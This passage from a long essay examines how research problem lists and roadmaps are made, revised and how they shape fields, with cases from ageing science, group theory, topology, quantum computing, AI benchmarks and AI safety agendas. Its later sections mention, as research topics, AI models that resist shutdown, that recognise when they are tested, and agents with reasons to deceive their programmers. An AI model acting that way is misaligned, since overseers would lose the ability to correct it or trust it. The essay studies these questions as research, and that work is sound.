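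No large government programme adopted the roadmap as its plan. The Pentagon's research agency supported work on building structures with fine probes, led by the company Zyvex. People from Zyvex had contributed to the roadmap, but the company had been pursuing that goal since the 1990s. Scientists have also made great progress in designing proteins and DNA structures, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the roadmap. This history is equally consistent with the view that a roadmap needs someone with money behind it and the view that funders stayed away because they found the end point implausible. If the second view is right, a budget would only have paid for a test of an unpopular idea.

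#### An open call about ageing

*Open problems in ageing science* (Talay, Belikov and colleagues, 2025) began with a website where anyone could submit problems, advertised on social media and mailing lists. The website collected 160 problems, and 24 scientists at a three-day workshop in Birmingham produced another 130. The team removed duplicate, irrelevant and badly worded entries, which left 204. João Pedro de Magalhães, who runs the laboratory behind the project, then chose the final 100. The result is a problem list, since it has no dates or order of work, though the paper's subtitle calls it a roadmap.

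To guide the choice, the team used language models to match the 204 problems with about 200,000 abstracts on ageing. "Why do we age?" matched 10,808 articles, while a question about measuring changes in the "homeodynamic space" matched one. The 20 most common problems accounted for 40.3% of all matches and the 20 least common for 0.2%. These counts are a poor guide to which problems are neglected, because a broad question will match more articles than a narrow one. Wording also affects the counts. Suresh Rattan, one of the paper's 30 authors, favours the term "homeodynamic space", but other biologists may have studied the same thing in different words.

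The Hevolution Foundation, which funds work on ageing, and a grant programme for longevity research paid for the project, but the paper mentions no money set aside for solving the problems. It is too early to know whether researchers will change direction, but an older list in the same field gives some reason for caution. Talay and colleagues judge that most of the questions about ageing that the biologist Bernard Strehler published in 1977 are still open. Few people now study the role of enzymes and ribosomes in ageing, for example, even though nobody has settled Strehler's questions about them.

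Readers also disagree about which of the new problems matter most. *A Research Roadmap of Open Problems in Biogerontology*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, attributes this largely to the lack of an agreed measure of ageing that could show whether a treatment works. If that is right, inviting more contributors would have recorded the disagreement more fully but done little to resolve it.

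In these four cases, control of money mattered more than the number of people consulted. The cases differ in too many other ways to establish a rule, and Hilbert's tenth problem attracted people without any prize. But a list without funding is at a much greater disadvantage in fields like biomedicine, where Myers found that scientists need large sums to change topic, than in mathematics.

### What broad participation costs

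Inviting many people to contribute may bring in problems that the organisers would have missed, and policymakers can tell academics which answers they could use. But the organisers then have to sort through all the suggestions. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reviews a procedure in which experts propose research ideas and then score them against agreed criteria. In its first 50 uses, more than 3,000 experts submitted about 10,000 ideas, and the organisers merged or discarded over half of them as duplicates or badly framed.

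Even after some suggestions are dropped, too many can remain to follow. *Ethics and health research priority setting* describes a study of priority-setting at the World Health Organization between 2002 and 2017, in which Robert Terry and colleagues found 2,145 research priorities in 116 documents. A funder could find a priority to justify almost any health project, so a collection of that size does little to guide choices.

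Group decisions also tend to make questions broader. A river ecologist and a forest ecologist can both vote for a question about how invasive species affect ecosystems, but the forest ecologist has little reason to support one about a particular mussel. Sutherland and colleagues noticed that groups liked to merge and expand questions, even though the broader versions were probably less useful to researchers and policymakers. They tried to limit this by asking for questions that a single research team could answer. *Setting the top 10 priorities for obesity and weight-related research (POWeR)* reports the same problem. Its many contributors raised so many topics that the final ten were general research areas, and the paper recommends choosing a narrower subject from the start.

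Sutherland's team left the British list unranked because they thought ranking would increase the pressure to write broad questions. They may have been right, but an unranked list of 100 gives very little help to a funder who can afford five projects. Wide consultation can still produce a short ranked list, as the James Lind Alliance does with its top ten. Astronomers also consult widely, but they leave the ranking to a small committee. This makes it easier to reject projects, though the people whose projects lose have to trust the committee. The ageing project went further and left the final selection to one person. That avoids the worst effects of bargaining, but the list depends more on his judgement than its many authors might suggest.

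Large exercises can also favour established groups. The people who chose the global conservation questions came mainly from organisations in Western Europe and North America, although many had worked elsewhere. Organisers usually invite people they know of, and participants ask their own contacts for suggestions, so a new approach with few supporters may never come up. The preference for familiar topics that Jucker and colleagues found would make this worse.

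Kark, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, compared the global list with those from Britain, the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Israel. The share of questions on each topic was strongly correlated across the projects. The same problems may matter everywhere, or people with similar training and a shared procedure may tend to write similar lists. The researchers expected more questions about water from Israel, much of which is dry, but about 9% of the Israeli questions concerned freshwater, compared with 20% of the Canadian ones. The countries' lists differed more in the kinds of questions they contained. About three-quarters of the Israeli questions dealt with solutions, while 22.5% of those on two American lists did.

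Choosing participants is even harder in a young field with rival schools. Organisers who invite only one school can write a short, coherent list, but the other schools will ignore it. Large consultations, such as the one behind the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, try to invite everyone, but organisers who do this will find it easier to include each school's favourite problem than to agree on which ones to leave out.

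## How lists are revised and retired

Problem lists go out of date as researchers solve some problems, find mistakes in others and lose interest in many of the rest. Whoever maintains a list has to correct badly stated problems, record solutions, add new problems and drop the ones no longer worth solving. Even careful maintainers fall behind. For example, the Erdős problems website still listed several questions as open after mathematicians had published solutions.

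Maintainers also need to keep earlier versions of the list. Suppose a funder lists a vaccine that needs no refrigeration as a goal, and five years later changes the goal to a vaccine that lasts a week unrefrigerated. Both goals are sensible, but if the funder then announces success, only someone with the original wording can tell that the goal became easier.

### Sixty years of the Kourovka Notebook

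In February 1965, group theorists (mathematicians who study symmetry) met in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, and set aside a day for open problems. Mikhail Kargapolov proposed publishing a collection of them, which became known as the Kourovka Notebook. Khukhro and Mazurov (2014) edit the collection and keep it up to date online as *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*. They credit more than 500 people with contributing problems. New issues came out every few years at first, and every four years since 2002. The 21st, in 2026, added 150 problems.

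A problem keeps its number permanently, so 4.2 is always the second problem of the fourth issue. When someone solves a problem, the editors put an asterisk and a reference beside it, even between issues. On the current schedule, a solved problem stays in the main part for at least four years before it moves to an archive at the back. The editors also record partial answers. A conjecture of Philip Hall's from the second issue made two claims, and in 1983 a mathematician published counterexamples to one. The problem is still in the main part, with a note that the other claim remains open.

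Khukhro and Mazurov report that mathematicians have solved more than three-quarters of the problems from the first two issues. Twenty problems from 1965 remain open, the last numbered 1.87, so at least 67 of the first 87 are no longer in the main part. The editors consider this share perhaps the most striking sign of the Notebook's success, but group theorists might have solved many of the problems in sixty years without it.

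Ten of the 20 problems that remain unsolved are to describe or classify something, or to find the conditions under which it happens. One is to find what conditions ensure that a group of matrices is orderable, with no indication of what sort of conditions would count. Problems like this may stay open because nobody can say when they are finished, but to be sure, we would need to count how many of the solved problems were of the same kind.

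The editors rarely remove an unsolved problem. They do so only at its author's request, because the problem was badly conceived or later work has made it pointless. Removal leaves a gap in the numbering, so readers can see that a problem is missing but not what it was or why it was removed.

The editors have recently begun to mark a problem with a special sign if an AI system has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed, and they ask readers to treat the problem as unsolved. Among the problems from the first three issues, they list three AI solutions that named mathematicians have confirmed and two that nobody has confirmed yet. If a reader finds a mistake in an AI solution, the editors delete the solution. This keeps the Notebook tidy, but nobody will be able to use it to work out how often the AI solutions were wrong.

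### Kirby's list and its successors

Low-dimensional topologists, who study knots, surfaces and other deformable shapes of up to four dimensions, have revised their best-known list much less often. Rob Kirby made his name by solving one of seven problems that John Milnor presented at a conference in 1963. Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024) describes how he then compiled his own list through phone calls, letters and conversations. He published about 80 problems in 1978. Discoveries in the early 1980s made the list nearly obsolete, but he didn't start to overhaul it until 1993. The second version, published in 1997, had 415 problems.

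The third version took longer still. Daniel Ruberman and İnanç Baykur began collecting problems around 2013 and held a workshop with Kirby in 2023. *The Importance of a Problem List* gave June 2026 as the expected publication date, and *Relative knot concordance*, a paper from October 2026, cites the finished book. Topologists call the three versions K1, K2 and K3.

According to Quanta Magazine, most of the problems on the first two lists were still unsolved when work on the third began, but many had gone out of fashion. The organisers therefore chose mostly new ones. In *K3*, their summary of the workshop, Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman say that they planned to carry over only a small percentage of the open problems from K2. Participants discussed each candidate until they agreed on whether to include it and how to word it, and the discussion often changed the question. A second participant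 had to approve the written version before it went into an editorial system like those used by journals. By the end of the week they had about 230 problems.

When the group left an open problem out of K3, a graduate student could reasonably conclude that experts no longer care about it, even though nobody has solved it or shown that it is pointless. Maggie Miller, one of the editors, told Quanta Magazine that topologists consider some subfields prestigious, while "nobody cares" about others. A mathematician who has spent years on a neglected K2 problem can at least still cite K2, because it is a published book.

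The editors debated whether to keep an online version of K3 current, which would make it useful for longer. But Baykur wanted K3 to remain a record of how topologists thought in its own time, as the first two lists are for the 1970s and 1990s. Baykur and colleagues also point out that a fixed document gives authors something to refer to when they solve a problem. This matters for careers because people writing recommendation letters mention when a young topologist has solved a Kirby problem.

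K3 is already going out of date. Manolescu and Rozenblyum's *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras* resolves half of K3's Problem 5.16. It presents two solutions and credits both to a Google AI system working "essentially autonomously". This is only half of one problem out of several hundred, but if AI systems keep solving problems at this rate, topologists will need K4 before another three decades have passed.

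### Lists that anyone can edit

The American Institute of Mathematics, which hosted the K3 workshop, had tried to combine a current list with a permanent record. Its launch announcement, *Putting math problems in proper order* (2009), describes software for online problem lists that could grow and change indefinitely. Each problem would have a permanent number and web address, and an outside archive at Harvard would store every version of every list. Anyone could comment and, after a later update, propose a problem. An expert would review each contribution before it became public.

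This solves most of the technical difficulties. A paper can cite a problem by number even if the wording later changes, and a historian can look up the wording at the time. But someone still has to do the editing, and the people who write these lists typically meet for a week-long workshop and then go back to their own research. The American Institute of Mathematics' *AIM workshop problem lists*, an index by field, still includes some lists as ordinary PDF files, which nobody can update without issuing a new file.

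### A quantum roadmap that stopped at its second version

A roadmap needs revision even more than a list does, because it sets dates that can pass before the work is finished. In 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity, which funded research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a roadmap for quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits lose that information easily, so researchers need to correct errors by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical ones.

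A panel led by Richard Hughes of Los Alamos National Laboratory set goals for five and ten years ahead. By 2007, researchers were to encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state to another set of physical qubits. By 2012, they were to run an error-correcting code with one layer of protection nested inside another. The panel thought this would take about 50 physical qubits, which was also roughly when ordinary computers could no longer simulate the machine.

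The panel assessed each rival technology, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits, against criteria proposed by the physicist David DiVincenzo, rather than choosing between them. A technology needed qubits that could be built in large numbers, a way to set them to a known starting state, enough time before they lost their information, a complete set of basic operations, and a way to read out individual qubits. Two further criteria concerned sending quantum information from place to place. For each criterion, the panel marked a technology green if experiments had shown that an approach could work, yellow if researchers had only proposed an approach, and red if nobody knew of one. The semiconductor roadmap used colours in much the same way.

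The second version, in April 2004, updated the assessments to reflect new experiments but left the goals for 2007 and 2012 unchanged. Researchers could therefore see which technologies were advancing while still aiming at the same goals. This was a sensible way to revise a roadmap, but the panel never published a third version. Judging by the timing, the work probably stopped because the sponsoring agency was renamed in 2006 and soon became part of a new one.

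Researchers missed the goals for both 2007 and 2012. Physicists in Innsbruck demonstrated repeated error correction with three trapped ions in 2011, but their method protected against only one kind of error. Google's 53-qubit processor, announced in 2019, had no error correction. The goals were precise enough that anyone could see the field had missed them, but the panel was no longer there to explain why, or to decide in 2007 whether the 2012 goal still made sense.

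The Kourovka Notebook, which began in the Soviet Union, is still maintained, partly because two volunteers can do the work without a sponsor. A roadmap that needs regular meetings of 15 or 20 experts is more likely to end when the programme that pays for them ends.

### The Singapore Consensus after one year

A recent research agenda for AI safety was revised quickly. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together researchers, AI companies and officials to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting agenda. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published an updated agenda in July 2026, after a second meeting that May.

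More than 100 people took part each time, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. All eight members of the original planning committee served on the second, 14-member steering committee, but only about a quarter of the individual contributors named in 2025 appear again in 2026. Some differences between the texts may therefore reflect who attended rather than changes in the field.

| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
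|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Seven topics, including the science of measurement | Five topics. Measurement loses its heading, and models that recognise when someone is testing them get an entry |
| Development | Includes model editing and "model organisms" | Both lose their headings. Open-weight models, AI agents and interactions between agents gain them |
| Control | Includes off-switches, containment and corrigibility | All three lose their headings |
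| Societal resilience | One paragraph under control | A fourth area, covering monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, responses to incidents, and infrastructure for agents |

Societal resilience means preparing institutions to withstand and recover from harm that AI systems cause. Bengio and colleagues made it a new area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The 2025 text already covered one part of it, monitoring the AI ecosystem, in the category of control. The sections on incidents and agents are much fuller than before.

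The other main changes also respond to events. Bengio and colleagues put more emphasis on misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. They give a separate section to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 this subject appeared mostly in a passage on resistance to tampering. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, and note that users can easily disable the models' external safeguards. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

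The removals are harder to interpret. *Corrigibility* research looks for ways to make sure a powerful AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Song and colleagues paired it with theoretical work on how idealised agents behave. The main 2026 report still cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown as evidence about risk, but it has no entry for research on preventing this. Off-switches have partly moved to the companion report, where "interruptibility" is one of the ten principles, and a passage on restricting what agents can do partly covers containment. Bengio and colleagues do not explain any of these changes, and their overview of the development chapter still mentions model editing, which is left over from the old structure.

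### Does the update record progress?

Most sections of the 2026 report open with a short note on recent developments, and some of these notes describe progress on the 2025 priorities. Song and colleagues had called for research into how training data affects a model's later behaviour, since studies had found that harmful data sometimes made a model safer and sometimes less safe. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. Compared with safeguards added after the initial training, this made the model more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the material.

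Readers can see other progress only by comparing the two texts. In 2025, dozens of steps of further training could often undo the best protections against tampering. In 2026, the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different techniques. Withstanding several hundred steps is also still very little protection.

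A few entries show the contributors becoming more cautious. The 2025 text said that researchers in mechanistic interpretability were trying to develop techniques that beat simpler methods. The 2026 text says the field's main goal is to find out whether new techniques offer practical advantages at all. For labelling AI-generated images and text, the 2025 text called for better methods and wider use, while the 2026 text describes standardisation and adoption as the largest barrier. For a funder, this suggests spending less on inventing new labels and more on getting companies to use existing ones.

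Many other entries are nearly the same in both texts. Both propose, in almost the same words, combining several ways of controlling an AI system and estimating the chance that they succeed together. Song and colleagues included a section on model organisms (deliberately flawed test models), which they described as important but underrepresented. That section was gone a year later, and a reader can't tell whether researchers had filled the gap, the contributors had changed their minds or the editors had run out of room.

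The 2026 report records progress on some topics but does not show what happened to each 2025 priority. Doing so would have been difficult because the priorities had no permanent numbers, and most were calls to improve, study or develop something, with no indication of how much improvement would be enough. The editors can add news to such entries and change the emphasis, but they have no clear point at which to close a problem. They could still have published a one-page table showing which topics they had kept, merged, moved or dropped, and why.

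### How often to revise

A researcher who chooses a listed problem is partly relying on the list to stay the same. A doctorate or a large grant can take four years, and the researcher wants the field to still care about the answer at the end. Maintainers who change their priorities every year can respond to new discoveries, but researchers then have less reason to rely on their endorsement of any one problem.

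Revising a list more often removes pointless problems sooner but also drops more worthwhile ones. Suppose that 5% of a list's problems become pointless each year, and that every revision drops 10% of the problems that are still worthwhile, because different people attend the meeting or fashions have changed. With annual revisions, a worthwhile problem has a 66% chance of surviving four of them (0.9⁴). With one revision every four years, its chance is 90%, but about 19% of the entries are pointless just before that revision, compared with 5% just before each annual one.

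In this example, researchers lose confidence only because the maintainers drop good problems. More frequent revisions would not hurt researchers if each one only corrected wording and recorded solutions. A student is better off learning today that someone has solved their problem than finding out in four years. This suggests correcting wording and recording solutions continuously, but changing the selection of problems less often and publishing a reason for each removal. The Kourovka editors come close to this. They post solutions between issues, but add new problems every four years and almost never remove one. However, they avoid the hardest decisions because they don't rank the problems or try to keep the list short.

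With a fixed schedule, everyone knows when the next change is due. American astronomers can plan a proposal for the next decadal survey years in advance, and a telescope that ranks highly in one survey is fairly safe until the next. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast the field is moving. In AI safety, a four-year interval would span several generations of models, while a one-year interval would be shorter than many of the projects the agenda is supposed to inspire.

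If problems on a list have an expiry date, each one is removed unless someone argues for keeping it. K3 treated the problems on K2 much like this, although nobody had announced an expiry date. If the quantum roadmap had included a note that its goals lapsed in 2007 unless renewed, readers would have known that nobody was maintaining them. Expiry also removes old entries without anyone having to argue against a colleague's favourite problem. But it favours problems with active supporters. Strehler's unanswered questions about ageing would probably have expired long ago, even though a list is supposed to help neglected problems get attention.

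None of these cases shows how the timing of revisions affects what researchers choose to work on. The American Institute of Mathematics' lists might offer a start, since some are editable and others are fixed files. Someone could compare how many problems mathematicians later solved from each kind, but the groups that chose the editable format may have been more active to begin with.

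## How a list can narrow a field

Even an up-to-date list can narrow a field. Researchers who take up a listed problem give up other work to do so, and if enough of them choose the same problems, the field can lose whole lines of research without anyone deciding to abandon them. AI research is the best-documented case, because its researchers have relied heavily on *benchmarks* since the late 1980s. A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a score for comparing methods. It is much like a listed problem with a built-in test for solutions.

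### How AI research came to use benchmarks

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, traced the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021. They interviewed 45 people, including government officials who introduced benchmarks, industrial researchers whose methods competed on them, and critics of what followed. Many leading figures from the early decades had died, so for that period Koch and Peterson relied on archives and academics who had trained in those figures' research groups.

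Early AI fits Kuhn's description of a young field well. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted machines to imitate how people think. John McCarthy wanted them to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. They had no agreed way to decide who was right, and they mostly tested their ideas on small puzzles, from which they could learn little about harder problems. Their main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. One manager judged projects partly by how nervous the researchers looked when presenting them. In the late 1980s, commercial systems built on hand-written rules fell short of their publicity, and most of the money disappeared.

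In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. Everyone would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987 with a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, and the next year it beat the rule-based system decisively. Counting correct words is a crude measure of speech recognition, but it settled a years-long argument about which approach worked better.

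Other areas of AI copied the contests. For about 25 years, several families of methods with different strengths competed on benchmarks. Decision trees, for example, were easy to explain, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label images from ImageNet, a large dataset, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below anyone else's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but graphics chips had allowed its makers to train 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Researchers soon found that making such networks bigger and giving them more data reliably raised their scores.

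### What happened to the other methods

Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI conferences and other venues published between 1993 and 2018. They used keywords to estimate how many new papers appeared on each of five approaches. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. They give no percentages for the other approaches' decline, but the same number of papers makes up a smaller share of a growing field.

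They conclude that deep learning crowded out nearly all its competitors and call the result a monoculture. The count of papers supports a weaker claim, that the other approaches did not grow along with the field. Many newcomers may have joined AI research because of deep learning and might otherwise have worked in another field.

The interviews suggest that benchmarks played a part. When publication depends on a top score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the best current method. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

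But benchmarks had coexisted with a variety of methods for 25 years. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to reviewers and theorists who also valued simplicity and efficiency, and partly to computers too weak to let any one method far outperform the others. After 2012, companies such as Google and Facebook, which had the most data and computing power, hired many of the leading researchers and invested heavily in larger networks. The paper's later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and reviewers had little except the scores to judge these networks by, because their workings were so hard to understand. Benchmarks probably increased the concentration, but this history can't show how far AI research would have narrowed without them.

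Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks both helped AI research and narrowed it. Benchmarks rescued a quarrelling field by giving it a shared test, and the field made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders set their goals. Koch and Peterson add that deep learning has even brought the field closer to its original dream of general AI. But benchmarks also discouraged work that did not raise scores, including work on methods that use less data and electricity or are easier to explain. Koch and Peterson think nobody can say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research.

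The people who choose the benchmarks also have a lot of influence over the field. A researcher interviewed by AIhub said that about 12 of roughly 400 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all use in machine learning.

### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees with all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they stifle creative work and favour large companies, but argues that they still rank models reliably. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the order of the models usually stays the same. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they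 retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that years of competition on ImageNet produced methods that were better in general, not just on one test. But it doesn't answer Koch and Peterson's criticism, because a ranking covers only the methods people chose to develop and compares them only on accuracy.

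Hardt is also less confident about benchmarks for language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so some models may have had more practice at the test questions than others. Many benchmarks now combine scores from a range of tasks, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change which strong model comes first. Researchers in atomistic machine learning, which models materials and molecules atom by atom, have similar worries. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) calls benchmarks a "force for good" but recommends planning from the start how to retire each one.

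In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks could only select neural networks because some researchers had kept working on them. This is their reply to people who cite deep learning as proof that benchmarks work. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines scored better and most researchers moved to them, but a small group persisted with neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples of neglected ideas eventually succeeded, and that nobody can identify the ones that were lost for good. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a reasonable argument for funding some variety, but it doesn't establish how much to fund.

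The history of neural networks also counts in favour of benchmarks. In 1987 and again in 2012, a benchmark let people with an unfashionable method show that it beat the methods most experts preferred. Without a score, they would have had to persuade reviewers who had built their careers on those preferred methods. Benchmarks seem to help unpopular ideas that already work, though they disadvantage ideas that need years of development before they score well.

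### Races for important problems

Even when researchers choose the right problems, competition can make them do worse work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this in structural biology, using the public archive of protein structures that was used to train AlphaFold 2. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project does it better but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model implies that scientists will rush them the most.

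Hill and Stein measured a protein's *potential* by predicting how many citations its structure would eventually receive. They based the prediction on facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers had already been published about it. They measured *competition* by looking for teams that had worked on identical structures at the same time. For *quality*, they used technical scores of how well the finished structure fitted the experimental data. One of these is resolution, the finest spacing in the protein crystal that the data can reveal. These scores do not depend on how interesting the protein is or how famous the scientists are.

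Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be part of a race. Scientists completed these structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for several signs of complexity, but this made little difference. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which have government funding to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much on high-potential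 proteins, but it fell less. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers who thought it was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results make a fairly strong case that competition lowers quality.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that when a team lost a race, its paper received 21% fewer citations. That penalty is much milder than in the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, where the loser gets nothing, so researchers seem to hurry even when losing still brings some credit.

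Other teams often solved the same structure again later, which recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually requires a completely new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. Giving the first team more time would have been cheaper.

Scientists picked these proteins without a published problem list, because they already had a good idea of which ones mattered. A list of problems everyone considers important may therefore add little to the rush, but one that persuades people a neglected problem is important could start a race. A funder can reduce this risk by paying some groups to be thorough, as the structural-genomics programmes did.

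### Crowded fields

If a list draws many researchers into a field, they may also find it harder to get new ideas noticed. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) looked for this effect in 90 million papers from 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

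Leading papers were also harder to displace in large fields. Chu and Evans compared each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. They also measured *disruption*, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers disrupted earlier work more than they developed it, compared with 13% when it published 100,000.

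Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors have to tie their work to the same few papers. New ideas may also arrive so fast that none has time to build a following.

But large fields also tend to be older, and a field may settle on a set of standard papers as it matures, whatever its size. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans allow for this by comparing each subject with itself and adjusting for the year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so the adjustment removes more than half of it. Chance may explain some of the remaining rise, because the leading papers in a small field may be only a few citations apart and can easily change places.

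A stable citation ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a field has stopped progressing. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure amounts of protein. It has ranked first every year since 1982 because biologists still use the method, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that nobody would call the field stagnant.

This is only indirect evidence about problem lists, because Chu and Evans studied the size of fields and not whether anyone had published a list. Fields grow for many reasons, including more university places and funding. A list might even help with the problem they describe if it pointed to new questions rather than ones many researchers already study, since they want scientists to find ways of focusing attention on promising new ideas.

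### Solving problems and building theory

Lists may also favour solving problems over building general theory. The blog post *Open Problems*, written by a low-dimensional topologist while K3 was in preparation, calls solving a problem from Kirby's list the "gold standard" in the field, and says that those who can't do that try a special case or a problem from another list. The author suspects that this is why the field values building general theory less than symplectic geometry, a neighbouring subject, does.

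Many topologists, for example, study how many times a knot must pass through itself before it comes undone. Almost none study knots made from rope with some thickness, although these also raise plenty of open questions and may matter more outside mathematics. The author also asks why fifty people should work on the same problem separately instead of organising a joint effort.

The author admits that Kirby's list may be a result of the field's taste for solving problems rather than the cause, and one person's impression of two subjects can't settle which. But the complaint deserves some weight because the author credits the list with directing much of their own research and still thinks it is crucial.

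The blog post suggests a separate list for theory building, but the entries on that list would probably be as hard to make well-posed as Hilbert's twenty-third problem. If researchers in a young field insist on well-posed problems, they will probably develop fewer new concepts, even though the field may need those most.

### Room for other work

People often write problem lists to concentrate a field's effort, and this can be useful even when most of the field works on the same few problems. It becomes harmful when people working on other problems can no longer get funding, publish their results or earn recognition for them.

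AI research has not failed this test completely. Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main conferences. But in 2014, after deep learning had taken off, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues submitted a paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The flat publication counts suggest that people could still publish on the older approaches in 2018, but the counts don't show whether those people could get grants or jobs.

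Funding is a bigger obstacle when the alternative work is expensive. Koch and Peterson estimate that training one of Meta's open language models from scratch cost $1 million to $2 million, far more than most academics could pay. University researchers therefore depend on companies for computing power and trained models, even if reviewers would welcome a different approach. In topology, recognition may be the main obstacle. A topologist can develop and publish a theory without a large grant, but may still lose a job to someone who has solved a Kirby problem.

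Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences score papers on two measures, such as novelty and benchmark results, and accept the best papers on each. They also want long-term funding and dedicated venues for exploratory work. Much of that work would fail, so a field that already knows its main approach is sound might reasonably decide not to support it. A young field has less reason to be confident that its list contains the right problems, so it has more to lose if researchers can't pursue anything else.

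## What became of AI safety's early problem lists

AI safety's early problem lists are now old enough to compare with what happened next. Four of the best known appeared between 2014 and 2022. They addressed different kinds of AI, and none was written mainly for the systems companies sell in late 2026, which are language models that can write code, run it and work for hours with little supervision. These four may not be typical of early lists, because famous lists often aren't.

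### Problems for machines nobody had built

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published the oldest of the four in December 2014. MIRI hoped the agenda's open problems would guide researchers eager to start early. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. According to a later note there, MIRI retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, on advanced machine learning.

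Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the agenda with agents more intelligent than any human in mind. Nobody knew how to build one, so they looked for problems that almost any such agent would raise. They also wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and whose solutions would help with safety in particular. Finally, they chose work that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. An agent with reasons to deceive its programmers, for example, can't be trusted to research how to prevent deception.

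One of Soares and Fallenstein's problems was *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but someone with complete plans of a complicated machine may still be unable to work out where a ball dropped into it will come out. They asked how to assign sensible probabilities in such cases. They also studied corrigibility through a simple puzzle about a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should have no reason to press it itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

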